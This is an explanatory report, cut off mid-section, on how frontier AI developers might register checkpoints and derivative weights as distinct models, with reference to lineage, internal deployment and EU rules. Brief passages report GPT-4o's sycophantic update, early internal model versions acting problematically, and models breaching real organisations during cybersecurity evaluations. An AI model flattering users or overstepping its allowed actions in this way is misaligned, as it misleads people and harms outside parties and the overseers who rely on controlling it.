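# Which Checkpoints and Derivatives of a Frontier AI Model to Record as Distinct Models

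## How one frontier model becomes many sets of weights, and what a registry of them is for

Companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A model's behavior depends on its weights, the numbers (usually many billions) that it learns in training. The public knows a frontier model under one name, but its developer holds hundreds or thousands of related sets of weights, including copies saved at different points in training, variants with and without safety training, smaller models trained to imitate it, and compressed copies that need less computing power to run. A model registry is the developer's internal list of its models, which records where each one came from, how it tested, who has access to it and what it is used for. Whoever keeps the registry has to decide which sets of weights get their own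 entry, which share one, and which are left out.

### From the pretraining run to the release

Development begins with pretraining. The developer runs an enormous body of text through a network whose weights start out random, and after each batch the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly so that the network gets better at predicting the next piece of text. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) describes pretraining as the most resource-intensive kind of training, which only a few organisations carry out. Everyone else starts from the pretrained weights, as does most later work inside the company. All the versions that descend from one large pretraining run make up a model family.

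During the training run, engineers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one moment. Checkpoints let them resume training after a failure, which will happen at some point in a run on thousands of chips, and check the model's progress.

A freshly pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions until it goes through post-training. Engineers typically train the model on examples of good answers, then on people's rankings of its own answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, such as programming problems with automatic tests, and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to success. Every stage produces more checkpoints, and training branches into different versions. Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills that Anthropic chose not to make generally available, went through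 substantial post-training of this sort. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company took "snapshots" at various points during training and also had different versions of the model, including a "helpful only" version without any safeguards.

For release, the developer picks one checkpoint, puts safeguards around it and often compresses it. Many later updates apply new rounds of reinforcement learning to the same pretrained base, so a new version number doesn't necessarily mean a new pretraining run. Two names can also refer to the same weights. Anthropic, for example, released a single model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners, has the relevant safeguards lifted.

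### Making new weights from old ones

A derivative is any set of weights made from an existing model. Five kinds are very common, and the definitions here largely follow Cesarano and Monperrus.

- A fine-tune is the product of further training on a smaller dataset, which adapts an existing model to a task or a style of behaviour. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so it leaves a complete new weight file as large as the original.
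- An adapter is a small add-on set of weights that engineers train while they keep the base model frozen. The serving software has to load it together with the exact base checkpoint from its training, because on any other base its behaviour is undefined.
- Distillation trains a smaller "student" model to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". The student has weights of its own, and its behaviour depends on both the teacher and the dataset of examples.
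- A merge combines the weights of several trained checkpoints into one file, for instance by weighted averaging, with no further training. The result inherits from every one of its sources.
- Quantisation stores the weights at lower numerical precision, so that the model needs less memory and runs faster. The compressed copy usually keeps the original's name, although its accuracy can drop on tasks that need precise numerical reasoning.

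Lineage is the record of which weights came from which, and how. The record engineers make at the time is the only authoritative one, because nobody can work out the lineage afterwards. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that repeating a training procedure on the same machines gives different weights, because tiny differences in chip scheduling and rounding compound over millions of steps. A hash, the digital fingerprint of a file, proves that the file is unchanged but doesn't show how it was made. Inspecting the weights doesn't help either, because nobody can infer a model's behaviour from them alone. In 2023, Stanford researchers found 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a public dataset of five billion samples. Without lineage records, nobody could list all the image generators derived from it.

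Keeping such records doesn't require elaborate software. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), which documents the post-training of DeepSeek-V4 models on Ascend chips, describes a simple working design. The process had five stages: continued pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, conversion of the weights to a standard file format, deployment, and benchmark tests. At each stage the software writes a manifest, a short file describing what went in and what came out, and registers a copy in a central list. The original manifest stays with the weights or test results it describes, so the lineage can still be traced if the central list is unavailable. However, this is one project with one main line of descent, while a frontier developer has many teams branching from the same base at once.

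Part of what a lineage record holds is size, and the usual measure is training compute: the number of arithmetic operations in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where a parameter is a single weight and a token is a word or a piece of one. The 6 comes from counting. For every token, each weight takes part in about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) while the network makes its prediction, and in about four more while the algorithm works out the corrections. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens thus takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Some models use only part of their weights for any given token, and for them the relevant number of parameters is the number in use. The formula suits pretraining best. In reinforcement learning the model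 also has to generate the attempts from which it learns, and a count of training tokens misses that cost. Regulators use FLOP as well, and the European Commission's guidance has counting rules of its own.

### Internal deployment

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making an AI system available only within the organisation that developed it. The system is past the experimental stage and does work that the company relies on. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, find this too narrow, because a model that customers can use may also do sensitive work inside the company. They count as internally deployed any model that a developer uses for privileged tasks, such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models or maintaining core infrastructure.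 The wider definition is probably safer for a registry, because a released model with an employee's permissions can do things that a customer's access would not allow.

Developers use their best models internally for a while before making them public. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Anthropic made a first early version available internally on 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April, 42 days later. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launching it. Delaney and colleagues believe that the internal period has since become shorter, but their evidence is thin. They cite three weeks of outside testing before GPT-5's release, and they acknowledge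 in a footnote that OpenAI may have tested the model internally for longer.

Unreleased versions matter because they can be riskier than any released model. They are often more capable, and employees may work with helpful-only variants. These versions can also have far wider access, which Kwon and Casper say can include reading proprietary code, writing to experimental code and launching training runs. Outsiders examine them only if the company invites them to. Anthropic was worried enough about Mythos Preview to hold a 24-hour alignment review, its first such review, before widespread internal use. It wanted assurance that the model would not damage internal infrastructure. Even so, Anthropic reports problematic actions by early internal versions.

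Kwon and Casper studied how four sets of rules from 2025 treat this period: the EU AI Act with its Code of Practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and a bill in the US Senate, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. They found gaps in scope, timing and information. On scope, SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a review of safeguards before a developer uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines that word. The Senate bill's ban on non-compliant deployment applies only once a system leaves the developer's custody.

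Kwon and Casper's finding on timing is the most relevant to a registry. Rules tend to be written for a product with distinct versions, which someone assesses once and then reviews periodically. A system for internal use has no customers who need stability, so engineers can keep fine-tuning it on the company's own code, connecting it to other systems, and forking it into variants that develop separately. Internal systems therefore tend to change continuously rather than at discrete checkpoints. In their example, a system passes an assessment in January, then undergoes daily fine-tuning and gains new tool connections throughout February. By March its capabilities may have shifted substantially, yet no single change was big enough under the company's own criteria to trigger a disclosure.

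Kwon and Casper argue from incentives and an invented example, without measurements from inside a developer. Delaney and colleagues also describe short-lived variants and small changes that add up to a notably riskier system, but they cite Kwon and Casper on the accumulation, so theirs is hardly independent evidence. Mythos Preview fits the picture only partly, since its internal use began on a specific date after a review, though further versions evidently followed. Weights also can't change as continuously as prompts, tools and permissions, which can shift by the hour, because each update to the weights produces a definite file that someone can record. Continuous change therefore gives a registry more files to record, with smaller differences between them.

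Regulators cannot independently find out which internal systems exist. The RAISE Act requires large developers to register themselves, but not the systems they run internally. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both provide for confidential summaries of internal risk, without the underlying test data. The developer's own registry may therefore be the only list that includes an unreleased model.

### The people who use a registry

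Evaluators need to know which version a test result belongs to. Unless it notes otherwise, Anthropic's results for Mythos Preview come from the final snapshot with safeguards in place. Some of its tests on dangerous capabilities used the helpful-only version instead, because a model that refuses to answer shows little of what it could do. Either kind of result can mislead a reader who attributes it to the wrong weights. Evaluators also need to find the unsafeguarded version. In *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the safety chapter of the EU's code for developers of general-purpose AI, signatories promise evaluation teams access, as appropriate, to the version with the fewest safety mitigations. The European Commission notes that the chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

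Security staff, by contrast, need to know where the dangerous weights are. Signatories of the same chapter undertake to keep a secure internal registry of every device and location that stores unreleased model parameters, and to set up alerts for copying to unmanaged devices. This registry records locations but doesn't specify how the company should divide its weights into models. Security staff have to link it to the list of models, because some files need more protection than others. Someone who stole the helpful-only version of a strong model, for example, would have its abilities without having to remove safeguards. Security staff also have to guard every copy of a file, even though evaluators need to test only one.

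After something goes wrong, investigators have to establish which weights were running. Cesarano and Monperrus note that AI systems tend to fail silently and keep producing plausible output. They describe a system whose answers get worse over two weeks while its document index, output filter and instructions all change. Unless the logs record which version of each component produced each answer, the team may not notice the decline until users complain, and then it cannot tell which change caused it. The same problem arises when a model's weights change but its name doesn't. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a well-known test of whether GPT-4 could recognise prime numbers. The model's score fell from 84% to 51% within three months, and OpenAI had published no list of changes that could explain the drop.

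Investigators also trace known faults forward to everything that inherited them. Delaney and colleagues record at least two incidents in which Anthropic accidentally trained on its models' written-out reasoning, which may make that reasoning less useful for monitoring. The incidents affected Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Identifying what else descends from the same training requires a lineage record, and reporting deadlines leave little time to reconstruct one. According to Kwon and Casper, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days under SB 53 and 72 hours under the RAISE Act, or within 24 hours under either law if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

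Finally, some employees have to report to regulators. SB 53, which applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and the RAISE Act both require large developers to submit summaries of their internal risk assessments, normally every quarter. Developers must also explain how they decide when a model has changed enough to need new disclosures. The employees who prepare these reports rarely want a long list of models, but they need some record of the candidates to identify the riskiest. Delaney and colleagues would have them concentrate on internal systems that pose a higher risk than anything the company has released. Charnock and colleagues would also have developers disclose whether an internal model is a fine-tuned or distilled variant of a public one, so that outsiders could infer what safety training it probably had.

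### Coarse and fine records

A registry with one entry per model family is short and readable, but it can hide the version that matters. If a model's helpful-only variant shares an entry with the final snapshot, a reader who finds reassuring safety results there will assume they apply to both. A reader would make the same mistake about an internal fork that has had two months of extra training since it was last tested. In both cases, the entry accurately describes the version that evaluators tested, but someone else is running a different version.

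With one entry per weight file, nothing is hidden in that sense, but the risky version becomes one line among thousands, most of them for checkpoints that nobody will ever run. Someone also has to fill in the tests, access and uses for each entry, and when there are too many, people leave fields blank or copy them from the entry above. An investigator with 24 hours to file a report is then not much better off than with the short list.

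Delaney and colleagues offer a partial solution to this for reports to regulators. They consider it sufficient to report on the riskiest of several similar models in internal use, if the developer explains why the report's argument also applies to the others. To explain this, the developer must know how the models differ, which a coarse registry does not record.

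## Choosing what one registry entry stands for

One entry could stand for a single weight file, a version, a model family, a product name, or all of a developer's models. Depending on the choice, the same company's registry could have thousands of entries or only one.

### The example family

The developer of the example family pretrains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and saves 120 checkpoints during the run. It then uses 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for reinforcement learning and saves 40 more, which engineers usually call snapshots. Teams across the company make all the other files from these 160 checkpoints.

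| Kind of weight file | Number |
|---|---|
| Pretraining checkpoints | 120 |
| Reinforcement learning snapshots | 40 |
| Fine-tunes | 200 |
| Adapters | 1,000 |
| Distilled models | 2 |
| Merges | 2 |
| Quantised copies | 6 |
| **Total** | **1,370** |

The main line of training takes 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of it for reinforcement learning. This family would have 1,370 entries in a registry of weight files and one in a registry of families. Neither count is much of a guide to risk. Adapters make up 73% of the files although each is tiny compared with its base model, so the file count mostly reflects how freely employees train adapters.

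### Files, versions and families

A weight file has the clearest identity of any unit, because a cryptographic hash shows whether two files are the same. The hash function turns a file into a short string (64 characters for SHA-256), and changing a single weight changes the string completely. Security staff can search the company's storage for the 1,370 strings and find every exact copy, including renamed ones. The search misses copies saved in another format, because they have different hashes.

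The same strictness makes the file a poor unit for evaluators. Engineers often convert weights to another format between training and deployment, as the DeepSeek-V4 project on Ascend chips did. The model behaves the same afterwards, apart from rounding, but a test result tied to the old hash no longer matches any file in use. Nor can anyone group related files by comparing hashes, because a quantised copy's hash is as unlike the original's as an unrelated model's is. The employees who report to regulators also have no use for a list of 1,370 lines.

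A version is a set of weights that someone assesses, deploys or releases as a unit. It suits evaluators much better, since it is what they test. It also suits the employees who write reports, because regulators ask about models in use and most checkpoints are never used. The weakness is that a person has to decide when a file has become a version. In Kwon and Casper's example, a system is fine-tuned daily throughout February, and each day's weights go into use. A strict registry keeper would open 28 entries for that month, while a lenient one would open none and keep showing January's test results.

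Security staff also can't rely on a list of versions alone, because it omits any checkpoint that nobody assessed or deployed. The 110th pretraining checkpoint of the example family could be missing for this reason, even though it may be nearly as capable as the 120th and a thief with enough computing power could finish its training.

The family works well for facts that all its members share, such as the pretraining data and the compute used in the original run. If investigators find something harmful in the pretraining data, the family contains the models they need to check. It is far too coarse for evaluators, since the released model and a helpful-only fine-tune would share an entry.

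A registry also can't rely on a developer's public use of the word "family" to decide which versions belong together. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) notes that GPT-3 was a family of eight models when OpenAI published it, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and that by 2024 at least fifty models could be called GPT-3. The original eight differ so much in size that each needed its own pretraining run, so a registry that defines a family by its pretraining run would count them as eight families.

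### Product names

Product names are an unreliable basis for a registry because one name can cover several sets of weights, and several names can refer to the same set. Their advantages are that the list already exists and everyone outside the company uses them.

GPT-4o is an example of the first failure. OpenAI launched it in ChatGPT in May 2024. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it had received five major updates by the following May. Each update involved new post-training, which changed the weights under the same name.

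The April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday the company had noticed a problem, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous weights, which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, the name "GPT-4o" had referred to the old weights, the new weights, the new weights with different instructions, and the old weights again. During the rollout and the rollback, different users probably got different weights under that name at the same time. An investigator with a complaint dated 28 April could not tell from the name which weights had produced the answer.

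OpenAI also had trouble naming the two sets of weights. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it could refer to them only as "last week's GPT‑4o update" and "an earlier version".

The way OpenAI built the update is another reason to give versions their own entries. Engineers tested many small changes separately, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and then combined them into one model. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have caused the problem. The test results for individual changes did not carry over to the combined model. OpenAI also evaluated the combined model, and the results generally looked good, but none of those evaluations measured sycophancy. A separate entry would not have caught the fault, but it would have shown which changes went in and that a test for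 sycophancy was missing.

OpenAI has also used names that it reassigns to newer models. *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2025), a post on the company's developer forum that reproduces its announcement of a March 2025 update to GPT-4o, lists the new model as the newest snapshot of "chatgpt-4o-latest". A dated name, which stays with one set of weights, was to follow "in the coming weeks". Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, called this "a somewhat frustrating way to announce a new model". The current name "chat-latest" refers to whichever model ChatGPT's paying customers have. OpenAI updated it on 6 August 2026, according to the company's *Changelog*, and again on 7 October, according to its later list. OpenAI recommends other names to companies that build products on its models. A registry can safely store a reassignable name only with dates attached.

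Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 show the opposite failure. In its system card of 1 September 2026, Anthropic describes them as two configurations of one model "sharing identical model weights". Like Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before them, they differ only in their safeguards. A third product, Claude Security, which scans code for vulnerabilities, also runs on Mythos 5.1. Security staff need one entry, because a thief would get the same weights from either configuration. But evaluators need to distinguish the two, because whether users can extract dangerous help depends on the safeguards.

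The same card also uses one name for different weights. Anthropic tested how well a helpful-only variant of Mythos 5.1 could run influence campaigns. The variant scored within the range for the company's Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic calls the result inconclusive because the test seems too easy and uses simulated targets. Recording that score in an entry called "Mythos 5.1" would attach it to weights that Anthropic never put through the test.

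Safeguards also have versions. Anthropic amended its earlier card, for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to clarify that some of the concerns it described applied to a prior version of the safeguards. A registry that records only weights would miss such a change.

OpenAI's naming of GPT-5 shows both failures. The system card lists six models under the GPT-5 name, each with the older model it succeeds. One of them, gpt-5-thinking-pro, is gpt-5-thinking with a setting that makes it use more computing power in parallel. The six names therefore apparently refer to five sets of weights, all of which the public knew as GPT-5.

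Public documents are no more reliable than names as a guide to what deserves an entry. OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card. AllSides (2025), reproducing part of TechCrunch's report, quotes a company spokesperson as explaining that "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model". That explanation fits OpenAI's statement, in its account of the sycophancy episode three weeks later, that it describes its safety testing in system cards for "big new launches". On its launch page, however, OpenAI claimed that GPT-4.1 was substantially better than GPT-4o at building websites, and that paid graders preferred its sites 80% of the time. Both claims can be true, because a model can beat a predecessor at one task without being the most capable overall.

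Safety results appeared when OpenAI later added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT. VentureBeat reported that the model scored 0.23 on StrongReject, which tests resistance to attempts to get round safety training, and ranked behind GPT-4o-mini and o3. It scored 0.96 on attacks written by people. A registry based on published cards would have had no entry for GPT-4.1 at launch, even though customers were already using it.

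Names also mislead when a model is retired. OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, but that nothing would change for now in the API, which lets other companies' software use its models. An entry marked "retired" would have been accurate only for ChatGPT, because the weights were still in use and needed guarding.

### A model without a name

Most of the 1,370 files in the example family would never get a product name, and these are the hardest for an investigator to trace. In July 2026, Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, along with an internal model, had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations dating back to April.

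An outsider who wants to know whether the fault persists can start from the two names, though these are imprecise because a model has many snapshots. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, so if any of its runs took place before then, those runs used an earlier snapshot. The outsider has no such starting point for the internal model, which may have been a helpful-only variant of one of the other two, an early snapshot of a model that customers now use, or the first member of a new family. If it was a helpful-only variant, the outsider can learn little from the incident about Anthropic's other products, but if it was an early snapshot, the incident may be direct evidence about one of them.

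Anthropic evidently considers the incidents relevant to later models. In the September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it raises its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", and cites recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. How much such evidence about one set of weights applies to another depends partly on how the two are related. Anthropic's own staff could look up that relationship if the evaluation logs include the hash of the weights used.

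Developers sometimes have a reason to be vague in public about a model's family. Charnock and colleagues note that this information can reveal a new pretraining run to competitors well before release. They suggest giving it to auditors and regulators first and publishing it after a short delay, which only works if the company has exact information to give.

### The developer as the unit

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would avoid the question of what counts as one model, at least in law. They propose placing legal duties on large AI developers based on facts about the company. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the last calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

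Ball and Ramakrishnan argue, in part, that frontier models are often not new, because developers create them by fine-tuning and combining existing models and adding software around them. A strict definition of a new model would require significant disclosures after every minor tweak. A looser definition would have to specify which technical features matter, and these change quickly. For example, OpenAI introduced o1 and the much smaller o1-mini in September 2024, the same month California's governor vetoed a bill that relied on training compute to determine which models it covered. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, o1-mini could outperform many frontier models at programming and mathematics, but the bill would almost certainly not have covered it.

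They also argue that some dangers don't come from any single model. For example, a developer might have a highly capable autonomous agent without dangerous biological knowledge and a much weaker model that has it. Together, the two models could create a risk that neither poses alone. A list of models also wouldn't show the risk from a thief who steals a training method or an employee who sabotages safety systems.

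Under this scheme, a developer would regularly report whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any model it was training, storing or deploying. It would also disclose any major decision likely to substantially increase capability, whether or not anyone called the result a new model. Where the developer drew the line between one model and the next would have no legal significance.

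Ball and Ramakrishnan address two objections. The first is that a company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the limit. They reply that courts already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious with so few firms at the frontier. They worry more about the second, that dangerous abilities may spread to models from smaller firms that the law doesn't cover. They accept that entity-based rules may then be insufficient, and admit they have no very good answer for systems behind the frontier.

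The argument is persuasive about who should have legal duties, and basing those duties on a company's spending also helps whoever keeps a registry. When a new entry triggers expensive obligations, a company has a reason to describe new models as updates to old ones. Without that incentive, it can divide its models in whatever way helps its staff.

A registry with one entry per developer, though, would be useless to three of the four groups who rely on the registry. Evaluators could not tie a test to a specific model, and security staff and investigators could not use the entry to locate or trace one. Even the employees who report to regulators would need more, because a company must know which models it has before it can truthfully state that none in training, storage or use has shown a dangerous new tendency. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal moves the question of where one model ends and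 another begins out of the statute and into the developer's own records.

### The units in published proposals

McKernon and colleagues come closest to a full answer. They want governments to keep national registries of frontier models, and they group model versions into families. They compare this to the US Food and Drug Administration's approach, which lets a manufacturer register a drug's different strengths together but requires a separate registration if the delivery mechanism differs.

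The family's main record would describe the version that ranks highest on each of four measures: model size, training compute, amount of training data, and specific dangerous abilities. A new version would need a complete submission only if it exceeded the previous maximum by some margin, with 20% suggested. Otherwise the developer would just report its name. Developers would check their entries twice a year. A version released more than two years after the original registration would have to start a new family, so the additional suggestion of a full submission after three years is redundant.

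These rules give odd results for the example family. The main compute threshold for inclusion is 10²⁶ FLOP, so at 7.5 × 10²⁵ the family would stay out of the registry unless it qualified in some other way, such as having at least 10¹² parameters in use at once. If it did qualify and the developer had already registered the pretrained model, the version trained with reinforcement learning would need a complete submission, because that training adds 25% to the compute, which is over the margin. A helpful-only fine-tune adds almost no compute and would need only a name, unless it did at least 20% better on a test of dangerous abilities. McKernon and colleagues concede that reliable tests of this kind did not yet exist when they wrote.

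Developers would want to put every model into one family to save paperwork. To discourage this, the proposal would hold all members of a family to the requirements of the strictest case, so a small harmless model would need the same security as a dangerous model in its family. However, the proposal never defines how similar the members of a family should be. It also requires registration only before public release, so a model that a company uses only internally would never appear in the registry.

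The 2026 proposals on internal deployment start from that gap, but they define their unit by its use or its risk. Charnock and colleagues use any model that does privileged work as their unit, but don't say when two related sets of weights count as two models. They considered asking how many internal deployments a company has at once and how long each has run, but ranked both questions below those about tasks, autonomy and monitoring. Developers would report every 90 days, or sooner after a "significant change" in how they use internal models, but the proposal leaves the definition of that term largely to future work.

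Delaney and colleagues use the AI system as their unit, including the tools and instructions around the weights. Their reports cover systems that are riskier than anything the developer has released. A system can qualify because it is more capable, has fewer safety features, or was trained with a method that makes misalignment harder to rule out. A helpful-only variant therefore counts even though it uses hardly any extra compute, which makes this test clearly better than the 20% rule.

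Their line between minor and major changes is less convincing. They class a single new tool, a fix to an existing tool or a new system prompt as minor, and rely on quarterly reports to catch an accumulation of such changes. In April 2025, however, OpenAI used a new system prompt to remove much of the harm from its sycophantic update within hours. A badly written prompt could presumably do a comparable amount of harm. It is safer to record every prompt change with its date, even when the change doesn't call for a new report.

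The European Commission has drafted its own distinction between models and versions. All these proposals concern what a company should tell outsiders, so they don't need to cover most of its files. The company's own registry has to cover those files because it must support whichever of these definitions a regulator adopts.

### A record in layers

No single unit serves all four groups, but a registry can keep a short record for every file, a full entry for every version, and a shared entry for every family, and link the three.

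The file record holds the file's hash, date, storage locations and parent, and the method used to make it from that parent. An adapter's parent is the exact base checkpoint it was trained with, and a merge has several parents. Training software can write nearly all of this when it saves the weights. The record should be kept after the file is deleted, because companies delete old checkpoints to save space while models made from them are still in use.

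People record information in the version entry, which points to the file that holds the weights, or to two files for an adapter and its base, and lists test results, safeguards, users and uses. It also lists product names as labels with start and end dates. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 would be two labels on one set of weights, each with its own safeguards. "GPT-4o" would be one label that moved from version to version, and an investigator could look up which version it pointed to on 28 April. During the hours of a gradual rollout, dates aren't enough, so the logs have to record which weights served each user.

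The family entry holds what every member shares, mainly the facts about the pretraining run.

The links are most useful when something goes wrong. Suppose engineers discover that faulty data entered the example family's reinforcement learning just after the 25th snapshot. The 120 pretraining checkpoints and the first 25 snapshots are unaffected, but the last 15 snapshots are suspect. Staff can find which of the 200 fine-tunes and 1,000 adapters inherited the problem by tracing each file's parents back and checking whether the chain includes one of those 15. A list of versions would not be enough to identify them, because a fine-tune's parent may be a snapshot that nobody assessed, and a single entry for the whole family would put all 1,370 files under suspicion.

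The same links help staff trace an unnamed internal model. If the log has a hash, they look up the file and see whether it belongs to a version with test results. If it doesn't, they find its nearest tested ancestor and ask what training happened in between.

Most of the work of running the registry goes into the version entries. As an illustration, if a full entry took two hours to fill in and one hour to check every quarter, full entries for all 1,370 files would take 2,740 hours to create and 5,480 hours a year to maintain. That maintenance equals about three full-time jobs for a single family. If only one file in ten became a version, creation would take 274 hours and maintenance 548 hours a year, less than a third of a job. The file records add little work, since hashing a model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes under four minutes at one gigabyte per second.

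Setting up the system is harder. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the work for their disclosures to be "constructing and reconciling an inventory" of internal models, although they don't estimate how much work that is. An inventory of all weight files is a larger job. Older files may have no record of their parents. Employees may also save adapters with their own scripts, which bypass the software that writes the records. In the example family, a thousand adapters could go unrecorded this way.

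A complete record is also a security risk, because a thief could use it to learn which of the 1,370 files is worth stealing and where it is stored. Only security staff need the storage locations, and evaluators can work from the hashes and test results.

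## Applying the European Commission's one-third rule

The one-third rule applies only to a downstream modifier, meaning someone other than the original developer, and not acting for it, who changes a general-purpose AI model. People often summarise the rule without this limit, as saying that training an existing model with more than a third of its original compute creates a new model. In the Commission's view, a model remains the same model however much compute its original developer uses on it after the large pretraining run.

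The rule comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the EU AI Act's duties for such models began to apply. Those duties fall on a model's provider, roughly the company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. When one company changes another's model, the rule is meant to settle which of them must document the result and answer for its risks.

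The Act places further duties on providers of models "with systemic risk", meaning models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The example family took 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, well above this threshold.

### The developer's own changes

The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the large pretraining run, which uses a large amount of data to build the model's general capabilities. Anything the developer, or a contractor acting on its behalf, later does to the model, whether before or after release, belongs to the same lifecycle "rather than giving rise to new models". The Commission interprets "model" broadly because developers distil, quantise and merge models iteratively, which makes it hard to say where one model ends.

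On this view, GPT-4o was a single model through the five major updates OpenAI made to its weights within a year, provided every update built on the same pretraining run. The example family is also one model, from its first pretraining checkpoint to its last adapter, with the possible exception of its two distilled models, which have their own weights. The Commission doesn't settle whether a distilled model is separate from its teacher. It lists distillation among the techniques that make a model's boundaries unclear, which suggests that a student stays within its teacher's lifecycle. But if the student starts from random weights and learns from trillions of tokens, its training could count as a large pretraining run in its own right.

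Continued pretraining raises a similar doubt. Suppose the developer trains the finished example model on general text with another 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as much as the original run used. This is later development of existing weights, for which the Commission sets no upper limit, but it also looks a lot like a second foundational run.

The law firm Clifford Chance thinks the Commission's answers on what constitutes a new model "remain partial". Its *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) raises the question because providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and a new model created by a later modification might lose that extra time. According to the Commission, the extra time covers the older models throughout their lifecycle. This favours developers who keep updating an old base model.

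A registry keeper who applied the one-third rule to in-house work anyway would get arbitrary results. The example family's reinforcement learning added 25% to the pretraining compute, so the resulting model would not get a new entry. If the same training had used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 35% of the pretraining compute, the model would get one. A helpful-only fine-tune would never get one.

### The April 2025 draft

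Three months before the final text, the Commission was considering a rule that did cover developers. Its AI Office, which supervises providers of general-purpose models, opened a public consultation on 22 April 2025. The *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* distinguished "distinct models" from "model versions". A developer would create a distinct model by doing another large pretraining run, and could also create one by modifying a model it already had.

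How much modification it took to create a distinct model depended on the duties in question. For the duties that apply to all providers, the modification had to use more than a third of the compute at which a model counts as general-purpose. The draft put that level at 10²² FLOP, so the threshold was roughly 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. For the extra duties on models with systemic risk, the modification had to change the systemic risk significantly. The AI Office would presume that it did if it used more than a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Anything else the developer made from the same pretraining run was a version of the same model.

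Each distinct model on the market would have needed its own technical documentation, public summary of training data and assessment of systemic risk. For a new version, the developer would have updated the existing documents and perhaps repeated the risk assessment.

Both limits were fixed regardless of the original model's size, and a frontier developer would have easily exceeded them. The example family's reinforcement learning used more than four times the higher limit. A developer that ran several such rounds on one base model would have had several distinct models under these limits.

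The final text has no such distinction, and the Commission did not explain why it dropped it, beyond remarking that models are hard to delineate. It did explain why it raised the level for a general-purpose model from 10²² to 10²³ FLOP. Several of its earlier reference models had used less than 10²³ FLOP, but it decided they were unrepresentative because non-commercial groups had trained them purely for research. The AI Office had warned in the draft that its approach to distinct models was "especially likely to change". The Commission had already taken the final position in a set of answers that was online in March 2025, where it said that different stages of a model's development "do not constitute different models".

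The April draft probably explains much of the confusion about the rule, because some of the summaries law firms wrote for their clients are still online. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Office Clarifies Key Obligations for AI Models*, for instance, describes thresholds for when modifying a model "can lead to a distinct new model". That was a fair description of the draft, but it is misleading if read as the current rule. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) compares the two texts and concludes that under the final one a developer's own later work is "never a new model".

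### The test for an outside modifier

According to the AI Act's preamble, companies may modify or fine-tune general-purpose models into new ones, but the Act doesn't specify when the modifier becomes the provider. The Commission borrowed an idea from EU product law, where a product may count as new after important changes to its original performance, purpose or type. Likewise, a downstream modifier becomes the provider only by making a "significant change" to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

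To make this easier to apply, the Commission added an indicative criterion:

compute used for the modification > ⅓ × training compute of the original model

In most cases this is really a limit on data. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, and a modifier who trains all of a model's weights has the same 6 and the same number of parameters on both sides. These cancel, which leaves

tokens in the modification > ⅓ × tokens in the original training

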